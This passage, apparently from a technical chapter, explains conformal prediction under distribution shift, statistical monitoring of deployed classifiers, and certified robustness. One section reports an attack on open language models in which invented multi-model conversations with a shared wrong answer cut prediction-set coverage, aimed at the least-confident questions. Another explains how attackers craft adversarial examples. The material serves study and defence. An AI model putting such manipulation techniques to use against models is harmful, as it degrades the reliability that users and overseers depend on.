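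Robust methods explicitly assume a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Maxime Cauchois and colleagues enlarge the sets enough to maintain coverage for the worst distribution within that limit. If the distribution of scores can move by at most 0.06 in total variation distance, the hospital aims for 96% coverage on the calibration data, uses the 961st score as its threshold, and keeps at least 90% coverage after the shift. If the distance could be 0.1 or more, the hospital would have to list every diagnosis for every patient to keep that guarantee.

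### Updating the threshold after each outcome

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. It makes no assumption about the shift, but it needs the true diagnosis of each patient soon after the prediction. The hospital computes its threshold from past scores as usual, but with an adjustable level α_t in place of α. After patient t it sets

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

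where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.018, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.002. One miss in ten leaves it where it was.

After T patients, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

The proof is short. Over T patients, the net change in the level is γT times the gap between α and the share of misses. This change is bounded because the level rises again after falling below 0, where the sets contain every diagnosis and misses stop. If it exceeds 1, the sets are empty, so every patient counts as a miss and the level falls. The gap therefore approaches zero as T grows, for any model and any sequence of patients, even one that an opponent chooses.

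For 1,000 patients the bound is 4.6 points, so between 5.4% and 14.6% of the sets miss the diagnosis. For 10,000 patients it is about half a point. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so long stretches with 20% misses are possible if stretches with fewer misses offset them. A method that listed every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and gave the tenth an empty set would satisfy the same guarantee.

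In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether weights improve on this update. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when none are similar, and updates the level online. On artificial data streams with sudden shifts and a 90% target, a threshold fixed at the start had 33.4% coverage, and one recomputed from a moving window of recent cases had 85.4%. Every method with the online update came within 2 points of the target regardless of its weights, so we cannot tell from long-run coverage which weights are better.

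The researchers therefore compared error rates just after a shift. Removing the update from their method raised this rate from 9.0% to 21.4%. The weights made little difference. At equally strict thresholds, the average error rates of the method and the plain update differed by at most 0.55 percentage points in every setting. A version of the update that runs several step sizes at once did as well or better in most settings.

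Results on real outputs were similar. The researchers scored GPT-2's continuations of 4,000 prompts for toxicity and arranged the prompts so that the toxicity of the prompts themselves shifted. Error rates after a shift were 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 9.5% with the full method and 9.3% with the plain update and a long window. Similarity weights therefore seem to add too little to justify the extra work, although with the full method the user doesn't have to choose a window, and a bad choice can hurt performance.

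Every online method also reached its target on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but the thresholds were so high that the system would have flagged at least 99.9% of them for intervention.

### Two collapses

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. Calibrated on 60 patients with a 90% coverage target, the classifiers achieved 80% to 98% coverage on 61 test patients from the same source, but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

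The data from the two hospitals differed greatly. The disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of those in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Eniolade also defined the disease in Boston using a formula based on a blood test, and this definition may not match the Indian diagnoses. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test, not a formal validation, and it is weak evidence of how far coverage would fall in an ordinary move between hospitals.

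The Boston results show that coverage can collapse without the user being able to see it. One classifier gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 23.7% of them. Exactly that share had the disease, as one would expect if the classifier declared everyone ill. Reweighting could not have fixed this, because the filled-in values carried no information about individual patients. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients at about chance level. If the ranking were purely random, 90% coverage would require giving both answers for more than half of the patients.

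Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then gave the models the same kind of questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the other models disagreed with each other or were all right, coverage instead rose to about 94%.

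With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did little better than the 7B model, with 63% coverage.

An attacker can greatly reduce coverage on a small share of questions while reducing overall coverage much less. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities, then attacked only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. Targeting these questions doesn't require knowing the right answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

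Likelihood-ratio weighting has no effect here because the questions are as common as before, so every ratio is 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input would make this a covariate shift, but the attacker can change the conversation at will, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90.0% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

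### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

Suppose a new scanner produces some grainy X-rays, and the classifier gives them a low probability of pneumonia. It might be that none of these patients have pneumonia, or that all of them do. The hospital has the same old cases and new images either way, so any method that uses only these will produce the same prediction sets. Sets that include pneumonia for the grainy images are needlessly large if none of the patients have it, while sets that leave it out miss many pneumonia patients if they all do.

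*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for coverage within each class, here each diagnosis. Without assumptions about the shift, no method can guarantee this coverage in the new population and also keep the sets as small as possible, even with unlimited old cases and new unlabeled images. The weighting methods are consistent with the theorem because they rely on an assumption, such as covariate shift, that rules out some of the possibilities the images alone leave open.

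The table compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class in their experiments, which had a 90% target. All thresholds were set on the old data.

| Change in the data | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, one → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
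| Human actions, another data set | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds helped greatly in the third row but not at all in the second. In the last row they helped the worst class, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. The old thresholds gave no advance indication of which of these would happen.

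A developer without labels for the new data can calibrate on the model's own answers, treating them as correct. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study this method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. With their score, the model's chosen answer always scores lowest, so the threshold comes out too low. The prediction sets then contain at most one answer, and coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. Their lower bound on coverage subtracts the classifier's loss on the old data and a term for the size of the shift. The bound holds if the classes stay equally common and the images of each class change only by a limited amount.

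On small photographs in ten classes, with an 80% target, this gave 70.0% coverage under mild distortion and 29.1% under severe distortion. The researchers then replaced the model's answers with random labels wherever it was uncertain, which raises the threshold. Coverage rose to 90.1% under mild distortion and 78.4% under severe distortion, but in the severe case the sets contained 4.8 of the ten classes on average. On handwritten digits with heavy noise, even this version reached only 52.5% coverage.

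### Auditing a few labels, or refusing to certify

If the hospital can obtain diagnoses for some new patients, it can recalibrate on them, and the guarantee then applies to the new population whatever kind of shift has occurred. Doing this for every diagnosis requires many labels. Han and colleagues apply an exact binomial check to each diagnosis, with a correction for the number of diagnoses. With ten possible diagnoses, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the hospital needs at least 57 new patients with each diagnosis before it can set any useful threshold. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, that means labelling about 5,700 cases. Setting thresholds more precisely requires more labels, about four times as many to halve the tolerance.

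Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, make better use of a small set of newly labelled cases by using part of it to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier will be right about a given input. If the old classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 0.70 for tumour and 0.30 for no tumour. They use the remaining cases to set the conformal threshold, so average coverage is guaranteed even if the audit model is poor.

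Zhou and colleagues tested this method on a mix of microscope images, 10% from another hospital and the rest from the classifier's original one. With 200 to 2,000 labels, every method reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary conformal prediction fell short of that on images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered those images more often and were about the same size overall, while retraining the classifier on the new labels produced overly large sets. A second version guarantees coverage for groups defined by the audit model, such as inputs whose estimated chance of being classified correctly is at most 70%. These groups capture the unreliable cases only as well as the audit model can identify them, which may be poorly when there are very few labels.

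*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for when no new labels are available. The user sets a maximum error rate among the answers given and a minimum share of cases to answer. The minimum prevents a system from meeting the error limit by abstaining almost always. The procedure estimates the error rate from old labelled cases, using likelihood-ratio weights, and the share of cases answered from new unlabelled ones. It then either certifies a threshold for both requirements or refuses if it can't support that guarantee.

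In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates when it had the exact likelihood ratios, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. When a rule used the estimates without a safety margin, its guarantee failed significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings.

The version with estimated ratios assumes that the ratio is constant within each of several groups that the user defines beforehand, as it is for emergencies and routine cases. Liu and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the user knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no procedure works for every possible shift, however large the samples. On real data, with calibration on one collection of reading questions and deployment on questions about news articles, the procedure did not select a threshold. A later analysis estimated that none of the thresholds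 tried could have met both requirements.

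## Statistical monitoring after release

A hospital can reweight or recalibrate its classifier only after noticing a change. To detect one, staff can keep comparing the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses and raise an alarm if there are too many errors. The exact binomial check is valid for a single test on a fixed number of cases, so its guarantee does not cover monitoring that repeats the test every day.

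### Why daily testing raises false alarms

Suppose the hospital uses each day's patients to test whether the error rate is above 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

The hospital could instead include all patients since release in each test. Successive tests then share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their expected value, implies that a false alarm is still certain eventually.

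Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated monitoring with an ordinary lower confidence bound that allowed for 10% false alarms. The false-alarm rate stayed within 10% when they computed the bound once, for a sample size fixed in advance, but soon exceeded 10% when they recomputed it as data arrived. Splitting the 10% among all the tests restores the guarantee, but the bounds are looser than necessary because the split doesn't account for the overlap between tests.

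### Betting against the classifier

A better method treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets that the classifier errs more than 10% of the time. Each error multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the expected factor is

0.1 · 2.8 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 1

so the wealth does not grow on average. At a lower error rate it shrinks on average. Statisticians call such a wealth process a *test martingale*. (Strictly, it is a supermartingale if it can shrink on average.) The bet requires only that each patient's chance of an error, given everything that happened before, is at most 10%. The patients need not come from one distribution.

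*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how often such a bettor gets rich. If the wealth M_t is never negative, starts at 1 and cannot grow on average, then for any c > 1

P(M_t ≥ c at some time t) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $100. Stopping early cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the bettor's average wealth is still at most $1. If more than 1% of bettors reached $100, the average would exceed $1. A hospital that raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

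If the error rate is 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.3 · ln 2.8 + 0.7 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153 per patient. Since ln 100 ≈ 4.61, the alarm comes after roughly 30 patients. Smaller increases take longer to detect, and a bet that suits a large increase may miss a small one. The table gives the approximate number of patients before the alarm for this bet, a more cautious one, and a bettor who puts 50 cents on each bet.

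| True error rate | Factors 2.8 and 0.8 | Factors 1.5 and 0.944 | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Usually never | 380 | 430 |
| 20% | 170 | 130 | 150 |
| 30% | 30 | 55 | 35 |

Splitting the money costs little, so practical methods spread it over many bets.

Each factor by which the wealth changes is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis. Betting also gives *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that stay valid even when checked constantly. A separate hypothetical bettor bets against each possible error rate, and a rate stays in the interval until its bettor's wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the true rate stays in the interval forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

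A long run of good performance can delay the alarm. If the classifier errs on 5% of the first 200 patients, the wealth of the bettor with factors 2.8 and 0.8 falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ dollars. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 240 patients instead of 30. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this delay by adding a new bettor with $1 before every patient and raising the alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches c. While the classifier meets its target, the average time to a false alarm is at least c patients. With c = 20,000 and 100 patients a day, that is 200 days. A bettor who started when the error rate rose to 30% would reach $20,000 after about 65 patients. This guarantee is weaker than the single bettor's, because a false alarm will eventually occur.

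### Separating harmful from harmless changes

Many changes in the data do not harm a model's performance. If more young people with clear X-rays come to the hospital, for example, the error rate may fall. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for an increase in risk instead of a change in the data.

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the risk from held-out cases collected before release.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in risk that the hospital is willing to ignore.
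3. After each new labelled case, update a lower confidence bound on the risk since release, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the classifier made 80 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound would be about 10%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm would go off once the hospital could be confident that the error rate since release was above 15%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which is divided between the two bounds. The loss must be bounded and the cases independent, but their distribution may change over time.

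Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to people. In another test, on prediction sets for small photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5-point tolerance.

Under drift, this test tracks the average risk since release, so it too can be slow to detect an increase in risk if the early risk was low. If the classifier errs on 8% of its first 2,000 patients and 30% of the rest, the average exceeds 15% only after about 930 more patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point, which again guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the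 expected delay of a related method varies inversely with the increase in risk.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on the conformal scores of the true answers. For each new patient, it computes a p-value, the share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects unusually high scores can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p each time. This factor averages 1 for evenly spread p-values, but the wealth grows if small ones become common.

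An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change in the scores, even a harmless one. WATCH reduces the number of harmless alarms by reweighting the old cases for covariate shift. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, a classifier starts estimating the weights, and the main martingale uses them from then on. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between images and diagnoses has changed. If both martingales have detected a change, the mix of patients has probably changed too much for the weights to correct.

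The method guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c. An alarm is false if the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the estimated weights are exactly right. An alarm can therefore result from badly estimated weights. It can also result from an unexpected improvement, because the method bets on unusually low scores as well as high ones.

The researchers created a shift in US survey data about medical spending that did not push coverage below its 90% target. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH adjusted its intervals and did not. On small photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones.

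They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers. The figures below are averages over 200 runs for weighted prediction intervals. Methods were allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm in the first two columns of results, and an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases in the last two.

| Data | WATCH, 1% ever | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% ever | WATCH, repeated alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated alarms |
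|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but its advantage was much smaller in the last two columns. The speeds differ partly because the methods test different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test uses only whether each interval missed the true value, and it must establish that misses have become more common. WATCH uses the full scores and reacts to any change that its weights do not explain. A hospital that wants alarms only for harm may prefer the slower test.

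Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that the weighted p-values in WATCH were always independent if the weights were right. When they used the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, it led them to a gap, and they now give a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Their monitor for covariate shift meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

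### Recalibrating as cases arrive

Some hospitals will want to update the threshold for their prediction sets whenever new diagnoses come in. A high-probability guarantee for 1,000 calibration cases does not cover all the later updates. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that fixed-sample corrections fail with repeated updates because, with probability 1, the risk exceeds α at infinitely many sample sizes.

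Their method guarantees that

P(the risk is at most α at every sample size n) ≥ 1 − δ

It chooses the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the calibration data is at most α − γ_n. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to 0.5, the safety margin is

γ_n = 1.44 · √( α(1 − α) · h_n / n ), with h_n = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ))

Here m is the sample size, chosen in advance, at which the hospital wants to start using the sets. With m = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method allows 74 errors in the first 1,000 cases, while the exact binomial check allows 84. At 10,000 cases, the limits are 890 and about 950. The margin shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln n / n), and no margin that shrinks faster can give the guarantee.

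In a simulation with a 5% target, many runs with a fixed-sample correction exceeded the target at some point, while most runs with the new method never did. On ImageNet photographs, the new method needed slightly more calibration data to produce sets of the same size.

The method assumes that all cases come from one distribution, or that the hospital knows the exact likelihood ratio between old and new patients. The method makes repeated updating safe but does not detect a distribution shift, so the hospital still needs a separate monitor.

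### Labels that arrive late, selectively or not at all

The tests above need true diagnoses. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid if diagnoses arrive late, but its alarms are then late too. If confirming a diagnosis takes two weeks and the hospital sees 100 patients a day, it will see 1,400 patients after a change before the first diagnosis that could reveal the change arrives. Collecting the 30 diagnosed cases needed to detect a 30% error rate adds little to this delay.

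Missing labels are a bigger problem than late ones, because the patients who get a confirmed diagnosis are rarely a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Because nobody else reads those images, the usual audits of disagreements between readers cannot find a tumour that the software missed. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software classified as normal.

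Such an audit can be slow. Suppose the software calls 600 X-rays normal each week, radiologists check 30 of them, and the share with missed disease rises from 1% to 3%. A bettor with well-chosen factors (3 for a miss and 0.98 otherwise) needs about 350 checked X-rays, or 12 weeks of checks, to reach 100. In those weeks the software would miss disease in about 216 patients, up from 72 at the old rate. Checking twice as many X-rays each week would halve the delay.

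Predictions can also change the outcomes that later serve as labels. If a warning about kidney failure leads a doctor to prevent it, the warning looks like a mistake in the records, and a monitor might raise an alarm because the model is working. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which models that predicted death or kidney injury could impair their own performance and that of other models.

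Some monitors need no labels because they track only a model's inputs and outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of monitoring at two British hospital trusts, using old chest X-rays and two commercial programs. At the first site, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. Control charts tracked how often each program reported each finding, adjusted for age and sex. They signalled a change for three findings from one program and one from the other.

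A rise in reported findings may mean that the program has become worse or that more patients are ill, and the charts do not show which. Each chart also had a 5% chance of a false signal, with no correction for the number of charts, so Luis and colleagues warn that some signals may be due to chance. At the second site, the odds that readers accepted a program's output rose by about 8% per session. The readers may have been learning to trust a good program, or may have stopped checking it carefully. The platform had deleted the corresponding data on images and outputs from that site after 30 days.

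### What monitoring caught at the Mayo Clinic

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report on 17 radiology programs that the Mayo Clinic developed and uses in practice. Together these run more than 10,000 times a week. The team greatly expanded its monitoring in 2024 and now combines automatic alerts, weekly control charts and yearly reviews.

The team found two failures by tracking the simplest measure, the number of runs per week. One program, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to its scans and the routing software no longer recognised them. The team fixed the routing rules. Another program, which outlines the prostate, stopped after a change to the hospital's computer systems, and the team retired it because a similar program was available. Before 2024, the team had often learned of missing results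 from radiologists.

The monitoring took longer to reveal why a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. When the program failed, the median time to prepare a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked different, and the common cause was found only in the annual review. A new type of CT scanner often produced larger images and thinner slices than the program could process. The team then stopped sending such images to the program and began developing a new model.

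In all these cases, a program produced no output. The clinic relies mainly on staff to notice and report wrong outputs, although for three programs it can also compare the output with outlines that specialists have corrected. Cook and colleagues do not estimate how many errors go unreported, so their experience shows that monitoring can catch technical failures but gives little evidence about whether it catches diagnostic ones.

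### Responding to an alarm

An alarm protects patients only if someone acts on it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a response agreed in advance. If a model breaches its limits, the hospital revalidates it in silent mode, in which the model keeps running but does not influence care. If the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version. The hospital also needs a rule for restarting the statistical test. Each time it resets the bettor's wealth to $1 after an investigation, it introduces a new 1% chance of a false alarm, so it should record how often it resets.

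Few developers plan to monitor their models after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. In a national sample of US hospitals cited by *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift.

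## Certificates against worst-case inputs

Error rates and coverage are averages over a distribution of inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs instead of sampling them from that distribution. Suppose the X-ray classifier errs on fewer than 10% of the hospital's patients. Someone who wants a false diagnosis, perhaps to make an insurer pay for treatment, can take an X-ray that it classifies correctly and search for a slightly altered copy that it gets wrong. The attacker needs only one such copy, even though these copies may arise naturally so rarely that they have almost no effect on the error rate.

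Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*. They are usually easy to find. Training calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, and an attacker can use the same kind of calculation to find how to change each pixel to raise it. The changes can be too small for a person to see. Many defences have worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones. A certificate is a worst-case guarantee over a stated set of inputs, usually all images within some distance of a given one, including those that no known attack would find.

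### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one with a certificate against worst-case inputs.

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Classify the copies and take a majority vote. A small batch, say 100 copies, is enough to identify the likely winner.
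3. Classify a much larger fresh batch, and use the exact binomial calculation to find a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning diagnosis.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 and the radius is 1.16, so no change to the image smaller than 1.16 can alter the majority diagnosis. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. About 99,100 of 100,000 votes would support p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.

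The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most votes from this shift divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the original diagnosis falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

where |δ| is the size of the change. In the example, the share is 91% after a change of 0.5, 63% after a change of 1, and 50% at 1.16. Any other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network's size or design.

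### What the sampling costs

The number of copies limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same diagnosis. If the true probability were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ, so n unanimous votes rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below the accepted failure probability α. The highest possible lower bound is therefore α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
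|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

With 100,000 copies, certifying one photograph from ImageNet took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

The certificate is also probabilistic because, although the theorem is exact, p is estimated from a sample, and an unlucky batch of noise can make the estimate too high. With α = 0.001, the probability of this is at most 0.1% per image, so a hospital that certifies 1,000 X-rays should expect up to one false radius. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new chance at a false radius each time.

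The vote is also an estimate. For daily use, a hospital would run far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers classified 67% of photographs correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Their predictions were both correct and certified for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3.

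These radii are small. Brightening every pixel of a grey 224 by 224 X-ray by 1% of the full range is a change of size 0.01 · 224 = 2.24. With σ = 0.5, even a million unanimous votes would not be enough to certify the diagnosis against this change.

### Proving a property from the weights

Verifiers compute with a network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes their task as showing that no input in a given set leads the network to an output in a given unsafe set.

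Take a toy network whose only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

and its output is y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Let y be the lead of pneumonia over the next diagnosis, so that the diagnosis stays the same as long as y is positive.

*Bound propagation* passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to rule out a negative y, because the calculation does not account for the fact that the two neurons can never both equal 1.

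*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the same holds with the neurons exchanged. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the bound in each case would be −0.2, and x = 1 would be a real counterexample.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so y is at least 0.5 without any split. In larger networks, such linear bounds usually leave a gap between the computed minimum and the true one, and the leading tools split only where that gap prevents a proof.

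Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Many verifiers for large networks are therefore *sound* but not *complete*, meaning that what they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true properties.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems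 in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: turn advice obeys set rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
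| Sentence filter for chatbots: same class for reworded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes: small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers: pixel changes up to 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights: pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier: changes to between one and all pixels | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

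The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network, but left 77 of 200 cases unsettled for transformers with two or three layers. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, x), and the transformer benchmark also excluded the easy images.

Researchers chose these benchmarks to suit current tools, with time limits often around 100 seconds, so a hospital cannot use the overall rate of 94% to estimate how likely a verifier is to succeed on its own classifier. For networks that control machines, engineers can verify a shield, a small component that overrides unsafe actions, instead of the network itself.

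Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these verdicts, 955, came from a single tool with a late bug, but α,β-CROWN also gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that benchmark could hardly expose a false proof because its designers had excluded most images with adversarial examples. ACT gave 10 faulty verdicts on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

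### Accuracy lost to certification

Training networks for certification makes them easier to certify but less accurate. The competition included some of the best certifiable classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. One network classified 83.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 66.0% were also certified to stay correctly classified if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

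Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that this loss is not inevitable. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. This is a good reason to keep looking for better training methods, but the proof does not show how to find that classifier from a limited number of examples. The proof also doesn't help where experts disagree, for example about a faint shadow on an X-ray, since images with different diagnoses may then be nearly identical.

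### Small changes and real threats

Real attackers can make large changes, such as rotating an image, covering part of it or submitting another patient's X-ray. Natural shifts in the data can also move images far outside any certified radius. If shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel changes the typical pixel by 2% of the range, the total change is about 4.5, nearly four times the radius in the smoothing example.

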